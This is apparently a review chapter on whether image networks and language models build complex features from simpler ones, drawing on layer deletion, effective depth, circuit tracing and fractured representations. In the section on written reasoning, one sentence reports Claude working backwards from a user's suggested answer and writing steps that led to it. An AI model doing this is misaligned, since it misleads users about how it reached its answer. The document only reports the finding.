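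The trained networks organised their layers by level. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced groups of symbols with synonyms and measured how much each layer's activity changed, relative to the difference in activity between two unrelated inputs. Swapping synonyms at the lowest level hardly affected layer 2 or any later layer, and swapping them at the next level hardly affected layer 3 or any later layer. Layer 3 could therefore build on input in which the lowest-level synonyms already looked alike. The networks learned all levels at about the same training set size.

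Networks with only two layers failed because they needed a number of examples proportional to the total number of possible inputs. Deep networks did no better when the researchers trained them in a way that leaves their internal features almost unchanged. Deep networks also failed on a version of the data in which every group was equally common in all classes. Their error was mostly close to that of guessing, even when they trained on more than 90% of the possible inputs.

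Depth therefore helps when low-level features are weakly correlated with the class. In the worked case, a typical pair changes the probability of a class from 12.5% to somewhere between 8% and 17%. No single pair is enough to classify an image, so the network has to combine many of them. By contrast, the grass in the cow photographs predicted the class correctly 95% of the time, so a network could rely on it alone. The model shows that networks can learn a hierarchy when nothing easier works, but not that they prefer one when the data also contain shortcuts. It also leaves out noise, ambiguous parts and irrelevant background.

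Cagnetta and colleagues estimate that CIFAR-10 should require between 1,000 and 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. They chose L = 3 and m from 5 to 15 because these values seemed reasonable, and did not measure them in the photographs. Agreement with such a wide range is weak evidence that real images have this structure.

### Later layers that correct earlier ones

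A natural guess is that training builds a hierarchy from the bottom up, so that the first layer learns its features and the next then learns to combine them. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that this would not work well, because early layers need later ones to get their own features right. They give the example of a network learning the function

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

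The units in these networks square their inputs, so a lower layer can represent the simple part, x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a higher layer can reuse it to represent the squared bracket. If the lower layer trains alone, however, training fits it to the whole function, including the bracket, which is too complex for it. It may learn (x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴, which wrongly mixes x₃ into a feature. Any layer added later would start from this faulty feature. When the two layers train together, the higher layer gradually takes over the bracket. The lower layer then has only the simple part to fit, and x₃ disappears from its feature.

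Allen-Zhu and Li prove a general version for a class of deep networks. Layer ℓ contributes to the target function with a weight α_ℓ, and these weights shrink with depth. Once the first ℓ layers are fitted as well as possible, the squared error in the features of any of these layers, k, is at most on the order of α²_{ℓ+1}/α²_k. If the weights for layers 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 0.1 and 0.01, training up to layer 2 leaves a squared error of about 0.01 in that layer's features, and training layer 3 as well reduces it to about 0.0001.

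They observed something similar in ordinary image networks. When they trained only the first layer of AlexNet, its features stopped improving until they trained the other layers too. Networks trained one layer at a time were also less accurate than networks trained as a whole, and at moderate width they stopped improving after about three layers. These results fit the theory, but they could also occur because a layer trained alone discards information that later layers would have needed.

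The theorem assumes that the target function is itself a network of squaring units, that the inputs follow a bell curve or a similar distribution, and that each layer adds much less than the one before. It also requires the depth to grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of input values. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, d is 150,528, and taking the base-2 logarithm twice gives about 4. So the theorem describes a mechanism that can occur but does not cover the very deep networks that motivated it.

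Some evidence supports the assumption that each layer adds less than the one before. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a network with two hidden layers correctly classifies more than 75% of CIFAR-10 images, and that going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point. This weakens the case that networks rely on a feature hierarchy, since relatively simple features appear to determine most of the answers on this dataset.

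### Measuring complexity in a trained network

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied how features grow in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and how much the network relies on them. They recorded the activity of its penultimate layer and learned a dictionary of 10,000 directions, ten per class, whose weighted sums reproduce this activity. The reconstruction preserved more than 99% of the network's predictions. In this study, a feature is the strength z of one of these directions in an image x.

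To measure how early a feature becomes available, they trained linear probes to predict z from the activity f_ℓ(x) of each of the network's n layers. They define the feature's complexity as

K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) · Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z)

I_V, the V-information, is the amount of information about z that a decoder from a limited family V can extract. Ordinary measures of information don't account for how hard the information is to decode. For example, an encrypted photograph contains the same information as the original, but without the key it is useless for recognising a dog. For linear probes, the V-information is the variance of z multiplied by R², the share of that variance that the probe explains.

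The variance is usually close to 1, so K is roughly 1 minus the average R². If probes at four depths explain 80%, 90%, 90% and 100% of the variation in a feature for blue sky, its complexity is 0.1. If they explain 0%, 0%, 20% and 100% for a whisker feature, its complexity is 0.7. A high K therefore means the feature is hard to extract. The formula and the appendix both support this reading, although one sentence in the paper states the opposite.

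Fel and colleagues sorted the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. Low-complexity clusters included sky, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Medium-complexity clusters included trademarks and features related to people, and high-complexity clusters included ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers. This supports growth, but K alone would not, because features with a high K become readable late by definition. The evidence that these features are also more complex in the everyday sense comes from people looking at the clusters, and Fel and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory.

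They then compared the 100 simplest features with the 100 most complex. After about the third block, the residual connections carried nearly all the information about the simple features, and later blocks changed it little. Information about the complex features built up gradually, both in the residual connections and in the blocks' own outputs. This gradual buildup is what we would expect if the network built later features from earlier ones, but the comparison does not identify which earlier features contribute to a later one.

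#### Which features matter most

The class scores are a linear function of the penultimate layer's features, so each feature contributes its strength multiplied by a fixed weight. Fel and colleagues defined a feature's importance as the average size of this contribution. Importance had no clear relation to complexity after one pass through the training data, but after 90 passes the most important features were mostly simple, and complex features tended to be less important. This agrees with the simplicity bias that Shah and colleagues found in experiments on artificial data.

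Complex features still matter collectively. When Fel and colleagues removed them, starting with the most complex, the network's performance fell noticeably. A thousand features that each add 0.01 to a score contribute as much in total as ten that each add 1.

The measure of importance may also understate how much complex features matter. It records how much a feature adds to the score of the predicted class, even if the feature adds just as much to every rival class. Suppose fur adds 5 points to the score of every dog breed, while a certain ear shape adds 1 point to the score for beagles only. This measure ranks fur higher, but only the ear shape helps the network tell beagles from other breeds. Fel and colleagues also point out that frequent features score higher. This favors simple features such as grass, because they are not specific to one class.

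#### How features change during training

Features that were hard to extract also tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5. Average complexity rose quickly at first and then levelled off, but it fell among the most important 1% of features as training continued. Fel and colleagues compare this fall to sedimentation. In their account, the network learns shorter computations for its important features, which makes them available in earlier layers.

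Fel and colleagues' data are also consistent with simple features becoming more important while the features that were important earlier stayed just as complex. They extracted a new set of features after each pass, so the most important 1% at the end need not be the same features as before. They also acknowledge that early layers may represent a feature in a form that linear probes miss, especially early in training, which would make K too high.

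The study covers one network and only the features in its penultimate layer, so it misses anything that earlier layers compute and later layers discard. The dictionary may also favour simple features, because it is trained to reproduce the layer's activity, and Lampinen and colleagues found that easy features account for more of the variation in that activity than hard ones.

### Circuits that combine simpler features

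In a network without residual connections, the weights between two layers show directly how one layer's features depend on those of the layer before. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines these weights in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. It defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them.

Olah and colleagues' most detailed example is a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects it to each simpler curve detector in an earlier layer. For a simpler detector with a similar orientation, the positive weights follow the shape of the curve, so the unit adds up evidence for short pieces of the curve at the right places. Simpler detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. Olah and colleagues set the weights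 by hand this way, and the resulting units behaved much like the originals. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) also reconstructs the curve-detection algorithm as an artificial network that people can interpret.

Circuits in later layers combine recognisable parts. A car detector responds to wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. Another circuit, spanning four layers, has two pathways, one for dog heads facing left and one for those facing right. The pathways inhibit each other, and later units combine them to respond to heads facing either way. Some units in this circuit respond to a head together with a neck, but only when the head is on the correct side.

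The hand-built curve detectors are much better evidence for composition than pictures of what activates each layer, because they test a specific explanation, which largely succeeds. Duede's criticism of empirical evidence for composition is about saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that a network seems to rely on but are consistent with many explanations of how the network uses those parts.

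The car and dog circuits also depend on the arrangement of parts. BagNets classify images well without using the arrangement of distant parts, and Kayyam argued in 2026 that convolutional networks respond to fragments of contour rather than to relations between parts. These findings are compatible with the circuits if InceptionV1 contains units that detect rough arrangements but classifies images mainly by other features. Olah and colleagues did not report how much the circuits affect classification, and they left it to later work to test the dog circuit by editing its weights.

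They describe their general claims as speculative, and they had examined only a small part of one network closely. They found curve detectors in several other networks, including a residual one, but call this evidence anecdotal. *Curve Detectors* also reports them in every vision model it examined in detail. There is less evidence that different networks build their detectors for cars and dog heads in the same way.

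Many units are also hard to interpret. One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. This problem arises in the car circuit, where the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. The network may still combine features there, but this is much harder to read from the weights of single units.

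### Removing and reordering layers

In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted blocks from trained residual networks, without retraining, to test how much the blocks depend on one another. Their main network had 110 layers in 54 blocks and an error of about 6% on CIFAR-10. Deleting almost any single block made no noticeable difference, though deleting one that reduces the resolution of the feature maps had a modest effect. In VGG, which has no residual connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

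They explain the difference by rewriting the network as a collection of paths. With two blocks, f₁ and f₂, the output for an input x is

y = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

Data can pass through each block of a residual network or skip it, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. Deleting a block removes half of these paths, whereas a plain network has only one path. Veit and colleagues conclude that the paths do not strongly depend on each other and behave like an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged.

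The formula alone does not make the paths independent. Because f₂ is non-linear, f₂(x + f₁(x)) generally differs from f₂(x) + f₂(f₁(x)), so block 2's contribution can depend on what block 1 has computed. The evidence for independence comes from deleting blocks. When Veit and colleagues deleted ten blocks, the error rose to around 20%, more than three times the original error, though they consider this a slight drop in performance. Deleting twenty blocks caused a severe drop.

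They also swapped pairs of blocks, and the error increased smoothly with the amount of reordering. If each block depended on the exact features of the block before it, even a few swaps should have raised the error sharply. But they swapped only blocks with compatible dimensions and left the resolution-reducing blocks in place, so blocks that work at different resolutions kept their order. The result is evidence against a strict order among neighbouring blocks, but it is consistent with a coarser hierarchy, with edges at high resolution and parts of objects at lower resolution.

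Training does not seem to require long chains of blocks either. Veit and colleagues estimated that almost all of the gradient comes from paths through 5 to 17 blocks. They trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks at each step, and its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network. *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth* (2016) had already introduced a similar method, which skips blocks at random during training and uses all of them for testing. In one experiment, the last block had a 20% chance of being active at each step, yet the network matched the test error of an ordinary residual network on CIFAR-10.

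These results are hard to reconcile with a chain in which every block depends on the one just before it, but they are compatible with composition over fewer steps. Each block contains two convolutional layers, so a path through 5 to 17 blocks has 10 to 34 layers. AlexNet has only eight layers, and a hierarchy of edges, motifs, parts and objects has only four levels. Several blocks could also contribute to the same feature, so that later blocks still receive most of it when one is missing. This would fit the gradual build-up of complex features that Fel and colleagues observed in ResNet-50.

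Accuracy is also the wrong measure for deciding between these possibilities. In the stepwise network with four digits, deleting block 2 destroys the feature in block 3 but leaves accuracy at 100%, because the output never uses that feature. A small loss of accuracy shows only that the network can answer without relying on the deleted block. The collapse of VGG when a layer is deleted doesn't establish that it composes meaningful features, since the deletion gives all the later layers a kind of input they never received in training.

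A better test of composition would be to repeat Veit and colleagues' deletions and record how particular features change. If deleting an early block removed a whisker feature from a later layer but left a fur feature intact, that would show that the whisker feature depends on the block, even if the network still classified every cat correctly.

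## Whether language models use their depth to build features on features

Veit and colleagues found that deleting almost any single block from a residual image network had little effect on its performance. Transformers also have residual connections, and today's language models have dozens of layers. A model could use these layers to derive one fact and then another from it, or to make similar small corrections repeatedly. Researchers have found signs of both, mostly in models from 2025 or earlier.

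### The residual stream

Because of its residual connections, a transformer updates the list of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) by addition. If h_ℓ is the list that enters layer ℓ, then

h_{ℓ+1} = h_ℓ + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here a_ℓ is what attention adds, and m_ℓ is what the small network after it adds. The running total is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for each possible next token.

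A language model runs its layers once, in order, for each token, so each layer can use only results from earlier layers. This also applies to attention, because each layer reads the other tokens' residual streams only at the same layer. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in two steps, a model must derive Texas in one layer and look up its capital in a later one. If it derives Texas in layer 20 but can look up capitals only in layer 10, the two-step method fails even though the model has stored both facts. A model that has memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin doesn't need the intermediate step.

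### What early and late layers contribute

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, mainly studied Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Most of their main measurements use ten problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They chose maths because earlier studies had found that removing layers hurts performance on it the most.

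They first divided the length of the vector each layer added by the length of the stream it joined. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline would occur even if all layers did similar work. If each layer added a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the tenth contribution would be about 32% as long as the stream and the fortieth about 16%. That decline is gradual, so it cannot explain the sudden drop.

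The direction of the contributions changed at the same point. A contribution that points the same way as the stream strengthens features already there, one that points the opposite way erases them, and one at right angles adds something new. After the first few layers, contributions in the first half of the network mostly erased existing features, while those in the second half mostly strengthened them. Csordás and colleagues warn that this measure can miss a new feature if the same layer also strengthens or erases old ones.

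They then skipped one layer at a time, passing its input on unchanged, and recorded how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them much less. The late layers still mattered about as much as the early ones for the next-token prediction. But skipping a layer in the second half for only the earlier tokens of a text had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and does not compute intermediate results for reuse. Results from the logit lens, a method that decodes the stream at each layer as if it were the last, are consistent with this, since the decoded predictions began to approach the final one around the middle of the network.

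These results are evidence against long chains of dependence within the second half of the network. A model could still derive Texas in the first half and Austin in the second, since late layers do depend on early ones. For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues report the largest effect found over all prompts and positions, so that rarely used connections would show up. But their ten maths problems may not include the cases that need such connections, and adding prompts could raise the reported effect but not lower it.

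The pattern also appeared in Llama models with 8 and 405 billion weights, and more weakly in two Qwen 3 models from Alibaba. But in a third, Qwen 3 32B, the early layers hardly built on one another's results from previous tokens. Around layer 40, well past the middle, the model began to combine what those layers had accumulated. A single layer gathered most of this information, so the model combined it in one large step.

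### Whether harder questions use more layers

If a model works through a problem in steps, the later steps should take place in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing one token's stream at a chosen layer with an average stream, which carries no information about that token, and checking whether the answer changed. In a simple arithmetic problem, replacing any number's stream affected the answer until about the middle of the network but had little effect afterwards, even for numbers needed only in the last step. The results for a two-step factual question were less clear, but replacements in the second half of the network again had little effect.

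For a more systematic test, they computed a depth score,

d = Σ ℓ·e_ℓ / Σ e_ℓ

where e_ℓ is the effect of skipping layer ℓ on later tokens. If layers 10, 20 and 30 have effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is 100/6, or about 17. Raising the last effect to 3 raises the score to 20. The researchers used 20 problems for each difficulty level of MATH, a set of competition problems, and 20 for each number of steps in MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain up to four facts. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

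This is evidence against the idea that a model uses more layers as a question gets longer. It is weaker evidence against composition, because a model could run the same few steps on every question and use only the relevant results. A hard competition problem may also need more lines of working without needing more layers for any one line. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain how the models solve such problems without using more depth.

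In their last main test, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the activity of each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from that of each layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, such as the middle of each model. They infer that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers. But even the best predictions may be poor, and the features that the linear maps fail to predict could be the ones that the extra layers make possible. They also tested only this pair of models.

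### Effective depth across sizes, training and tasks

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) quantifies these observations by measuring effective depth, the layer at which a model stops building features and starts refining its prediction. One measure is the layer where contributions switch from erasing to strengthening. The other uses the logit lens to find where the divergence between the decoded and final predictions falls below half its maximum. The table gives both measures for models with 14 and 32 billion weights. The "reasoning" versions learned from long written solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason in writing. HellaSwag tests everyday language understanding, and AIME is a difficult school mathematics contest.

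| Model | Layers | Switch to strengthening: HellaSwag / GSM8K / AIME | Divergence halved: HellaSwag / GSM8K / AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48 | 27 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 40 / 42 |
| 14B, reasoning | 48 | 26 / 30 / 30 | 40 / 39 / 41 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 64 | 43 / 46 / 46 | 60 / 57 / 59 |
| 32B, reasoning | 64 | 42 / 42 / 46 | 58 / 55 / 57 |

Hu and colleagues found that reasoning training did not increase effective depth, and that models used hardly more layers on contest problems than on grade-school ones. Larger models also used roughly the same share of their layers as smaller ones. This last comparison is less reliable, because the two smaller base models were specialised for mathematics and the two larger ones were not.

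The two measures give different estimates of how much depth goes unused. The change of direction puts these models' effective depth at about 55% to 75% of their layers, while the logit lens puts it at about 85% to 95%, which leaves little of the network for refinement alone. Hu and colleagues describe their measures as somewhat unstable. For the smallest reasoning model, the logit lens put effective depth at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

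### Why deeper models still perform better

Developers keep adding layers to language models, which would be hard to explain if the extra layers only repeated earlier work. Csordás and colleagues compared 132 base models from a public leaderboard and found that depth predicted performance even after they controlled for the width of the residual stream and of the small networks in each layer (p < 0.0001). The result held when they accounted for model family. They did not control for the amount of training data, which may explain some of the deeper models' advantage.

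Either composition or averaging could explain why depth helps. Suppose each of ℓ layers estimates the right prediction with independent errors of variance σ². The average of the estimates then has variance σ²/ℓ. Near the best possible prediction, the loss (the error that training reduces) grows with the square of the deviation, so the part of the loss caused by these errors falls as 1/ℓ.

Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, found roughly this relation. They fitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla language models with the formula

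L = c_m/m^{α_m} + c_ℓ/ℓ^{α_ℓ} + c_D/D^{α_D} + L₀

where m is the model's width, ℓ its number of layers and D the amount of training data. L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the c's and α's are fitted constants. The exponent for depth was 1.2 ± 0.3. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far each layer turned the stream in Pythia, a family of open models. In one model, the middle layers all turned the stream by similar amounts for 99.6% of tokens. In deeper models, each middle layer turned it less. The researchers had expected that if layers composed, simple inputs would settle early and deeper models would add new stages on top of the old ones. They conclude that most layers average rather than compose, though the first and last layers seem to have distinct roles. *Emergent Inverse-Depth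 Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) proposes that non-linearity in attention produces this averaging.

The loss curve does not settle whether language models build features on features. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with small artificial networks, layers that followed a smooth path to the answer gave an exponent near 1 early in training and about 3 after longer training. It is also hard to infer an update's content from its size. The typical turn in the Pythia model was about 26 degrees per layer, large enough to include a new feature for Texas. And since the loss is an average over all tokens, most of which need no chain of facts, composition could matter greatly for a few questions and barely affect the curve.

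### Models that derive Texas before Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic looked directly for features built on other features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller commercial models. They trained a replacement for the small networks in the model's layers, made of 30 million features that are often easy to interpret and few of which are active on any one text. They then used circuit tracing to map which features influenced which others on a single prompt.

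For the Dallas question, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote the answer "Austin". The trace describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and Claude gave other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

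The swap shows that the model used the intermediate fact, and the suppression shows that this fact depended on Dallas. For this question, the model therefore built one feature from another and used the result. It also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so both the two-step path and a memorised association contributed to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues chose successful cases to present, and report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

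*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) repeated the test on 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries, using Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. A language model grouped the traced features by meaning and found a group for the intermediate state or country in 97 cases. Suppressing these groups lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling their activity raised it. The Dallas result is therefore not an isolated case, though all 100 questions have the same two-step form.

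The results of circuit tracing and layer skipping agree more than the conclusions drawn from them suggest. In Anthropic's traces, the important features of earlier tokens are usually in the early layers, while those of the final token occur throughout the network. This fits the layer-skipping finding that late layers hardly affect later tokens. Csordás and colleagues also accept that models combine simple operations into larger ones, but say they know of no evidence for a more flexible kind of composition, in which a model sometimes outputs a mechanism's result and sometimes passes it to another mechanism.

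*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence close to this in a small, controlled model. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts and on questions that chained two of them. The model represented the intermediate answer by layer 5 and the final answer in later layers. The researchers then replaced the intermediate representation with one from a single-fact question that had the same item as its final answer. Late in training, the model still answered the chained question correctly after this replacement, so it could use the same representation as an answer or as a step towards one.

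The experiment also showed a limit to this composition. Accuracy stayed near chance when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own, never as the second half of a chain. The lower layers could retrieve the fact, but it was needed in the upper layers, which had learned only to turn a finished answer into output. This is the failure described above, in which the model derives Texas too late to look up its capital.

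### The order in which answers appear

Liu and colleagues summarise an older account of language models, in which the early layers handle grammar, the middle ones meaning and the last ones complex reasoning. Anthropic's traces suggest instead that abstraction rises and then falls. They typically begin with features for particular words, pass through abstract concepts and end with features that promote particular output words. As in image networks, neither order by itself is evidence that later features are built from earlier ones.

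On questions that need a longer chain of steps, the final answer can become readable before the first intermediate answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) decoded the residual streams of two open models, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, on MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. On two-step questions, the intermediate answer became readable first. On four-step questions, Llama 3's final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate answer was readable at the question's subject from layer 5.6. The researchers suggest that early layers recall many associated facts at once and later layers select among them. An answer that is readable early may not yet influence the output, so a model could first reach it by association and still confirm it step by step.

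Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* that easier predictions settle earlier, which seems to conflict with the claim that models use a fixed depth. Words such as "the" became the top prediction in earlier layers than nouns and verbs. However, in one Pythia model, more than 75% of first-layer predictions were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third of final predictions. If a model's early predictions default to "the", they will be right whenever "the" is correct, whether or not the model has finished any computation.

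An intervention by Gupta and colleagues is stronger evidence for stages. On multiple-choice questions, the models first narrowed the possibilities to the letters A to D and then chose among them. The researchers inserted activity from a task whose answers were "positive" and "negative". When they inserted it early in the network, the model still answered with a letter, but when they inserted it late, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

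### Removing layers while a model writes

Late layers seem to matter more when a model has to write out its answer. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed single layers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B. When they only compared the probabilities of the listed answers to exam questions, removing any layer after the first few did little harm. When the models had to generate the answer, removing middle and late layers lowered accuracy substantially. On GSM8K, removing certain layers from Qwen 3 8B, such as 6, 23 and 35, lowered accuracy by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases.

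*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) likewise reports that removing one layer could sharply reduce performance in maths and coding but had little effect on summarisation. Which layers mattered varied between models and tasks.

These drops may have causes other than a lost step in a chain of features. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) shows that errors from removed layers accumulate as a model generates text. If a missing layer adds a 1% chance of a serious mistake at each token, a 100-token solution has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Summaries are also long, but a poorly chosen word rarely ruins them the way a wrong digit can ruin a calculation. Removing one of the last layers may also damage the model's ability to put a finished result into words.

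### Written reasoning and reused layers

When a model writes down an intermediate result, that result re-enters the network at the first layer. A 48-layer model that writes 100 tokens can therefore pass information through as many as 4,800 layers in sequence. Csordás and colleagues suggest that written reasoning compensates for the lack of composition across layers. Hu and colleagues' results fit this suggestion, since training models to reason improved their performance without increasing their effective depth. But a model may not rely on the steps it writes. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude worked backwards from the user's suggested answer and wrote steps that led to it.

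Reusing layers can let a model combine facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers of their model share weights with the bottom four, so the data passed through the same layers twice. The model then succeeded on the chains it had failed on before, because a fact available on the first pass was also available on the second.

Csordás and colleagues trained another layer-sharing model, MoEUT, on arithmetic and compared it with standard transformers. MoEUT used more of its depth in the four problems they examined by erasure, but it was not always more accurate. On one set of problems longer than those in training, it scored 36% and the standard model scored 41%. When the models were trained to predict only the answers, and not the text of the questions, MoEUT scored 63% and the standard model 48%.

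In the same experiment, standard transformers trained from scratch also used more depth for later steps. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model on arithmetic barely had this effect. The fixed depth found in large language models is therefore not inevitable in a transformer, and general training on text may be partly responsible.

### Observations that would decide between composition and refinement

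Researchers could test for longer chains by extending the Texas–California swap to questions with three or more steps. They would replace each intermediate fact at successive layers and record the last layer at which the replacement still changes the answer. If the model uses each fact to find the next, this layer should be later for the second intermediate fact than for the first, and replacing the first should also change the second. Neither result should appear if the model retrieves all the facts in parallel.

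Training shallow and deep models on the same chains of invented facts would show what extra layers add. Using invented facts rules out memorised links between the start and end of a chain. Each fact would also have to appear as a later step during training, so that the upper layers can learn to use it. If depth allows composition, deeper models should answer longer chains without writing out the intermediate steps. If depth mainly averages out errors, extra layers should make models more accurate on the chains they can already answer but not let them answer longer ones.

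## Networks with the same output and different internal organisation

Claude reached "Austin" partly by deriving Texas and partly through a memorised link from Dallas, and either route gives the same answer. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue that networks can differ internally much more than this and still produce the same correct outputs. They use "representational optimism" for the belief that better performance brings better internal representations. They hypothesise that training a network towards a fixed objective, usually by gradient descent, tends to produce what they call a fractured entangled representation.

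### Fracture and entanglement

A concept is fractured when unconnected parts of a network each handle it. If a model adds numbers with one mechanism in physics questions and another in calculus questions, training that improves the first does not improve the second. Concepts are entangled when mechanisms that should be independent affect each other. For example, the units in an image generator that change a person's hair colour might also change the foliage in the background. Kumar and colleagues suspect that this kind of organisation causes polysemantic units.

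The opposite ideal is a unified factored representation, which uses the same mechanism wherever a given regularity applies and keeps independent properties separate. A network that draws an apple this way might have one weight that changes the stem's angle without changing the rest of the apple.

Two small networks that compute y = |x|, whose graph is a V, show the difference:

A: y = k · [max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]

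B: y = p · max(0, x) + q · max(0, −x)

With k = p = q = 1, the two networks give the same output for every x. Raising k to 1.2 makes both arms of the V steeper, but raising p to 1.2 changes only the right arm. Network B is fractured because it stores the slope twice. Adding two units to B that both compute max(0, x + 1), with output weights of 1 and −1, leaves the output unchanged because they cancel. But B is then entangled as well, because changing either of those weights distorts both arms.

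### Drawing the same skull twice

Kumar and colleagues compared networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns that pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every position in a 256 × 256 grid produces the whole picture. Recording one hidden unit's activation at every position also produces a picture, which is a complete record of what the unit does. Zeiler and Fergus's visualizations, by contrast, showed only the nine strongest responses of each feature map.

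The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures without a preset target image. A user saw 15 images, each drawn by a small network, and chose one or more as parents. An evolutionary algorithm then mutated and recombined the parents' networks, sometimes adding units or connections. Users could publish their results for others to continue from.

The evolved networks have irregular wiring, with connections that skip several layers. Kumar and colleagues rewrote them as ordinary layers by adding units that pass a value along unchanged, which preserves the computation. They then gave the same layers new random weights and trained them by gradient descent to match the evolved image, using all the pixels for 100,000 steps. The trained network could represent the evolved solution, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why it learned a different one.

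The two networks produce skulls that look the same, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of its units show a pattern that no earlier layer contains. In the trained network, Kumar and colleagues found irregular, finely detailed patterns, with no symmetry until the output layer.

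Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth, and another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the skull and usually breaks its symmetry. The butterfly gave similar results, and its trained network encodes the two wings separately. In the evolved apple network, some weights control only the background, the body or the stem. The trained network has a weight that changes the apple's size, but it also alters the stem. They judged the results by eye and chose which examples to print, but also published the full set.

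### What a perfect score leaves open

A network that relies on a shortcut makes errors when tested under the right conditions. But every pixel in the picture is a test case for the trained skull network, and it gets them all right. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general situation, in which two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still disagree under intervention. A perfect score alone is therefore no evidence of good internal organisation. Accuracy might still tend to go with good organisation among large networks, but that would need separate evidence.

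The difference matters when changing the network or extending it to new inputs. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that a hand-built network for |x| computes it correctly for any x, whereas networks trained on a limited interval do not extend the pattern systematically. They also concede that several good organisations can fit the same data. Between −1 and 1, |x| is also one stretch of a repeating triangular wave, and a network built around the wave would be just as orderly. Which organisation is better depends on what the network will be used for next.

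### Objections to the comparison

Each of these tiny networks draws only one image, and Kumar and colleagues accept that this is a toy domain. They argue that the image corresponds to everything a large model can do, rather than to one picture from an image generator, because it shows the network's response to every possible input. This analogy clarifies what fracture would mean in a large model but gives no reason to expect it. A network that had to draw thousands of skulls might be forced to represent their symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that data will always be sparse at the frontiers of knowledge, where a unified representation would be most useful.

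Both sets of networks mix unusual activation functions, such as sine waves and bell curves, so these functions alone don't seem to explain the difference in organisation. A single bell-curve unit applied to the horizontal coordinate is already symmetric, yet the trained networks that had these functions were disorganised, as were versions that used only max(0, z). In the skull version, stray patterns on the hidden units cancelled out at the output, much like the two extra units in the example above.

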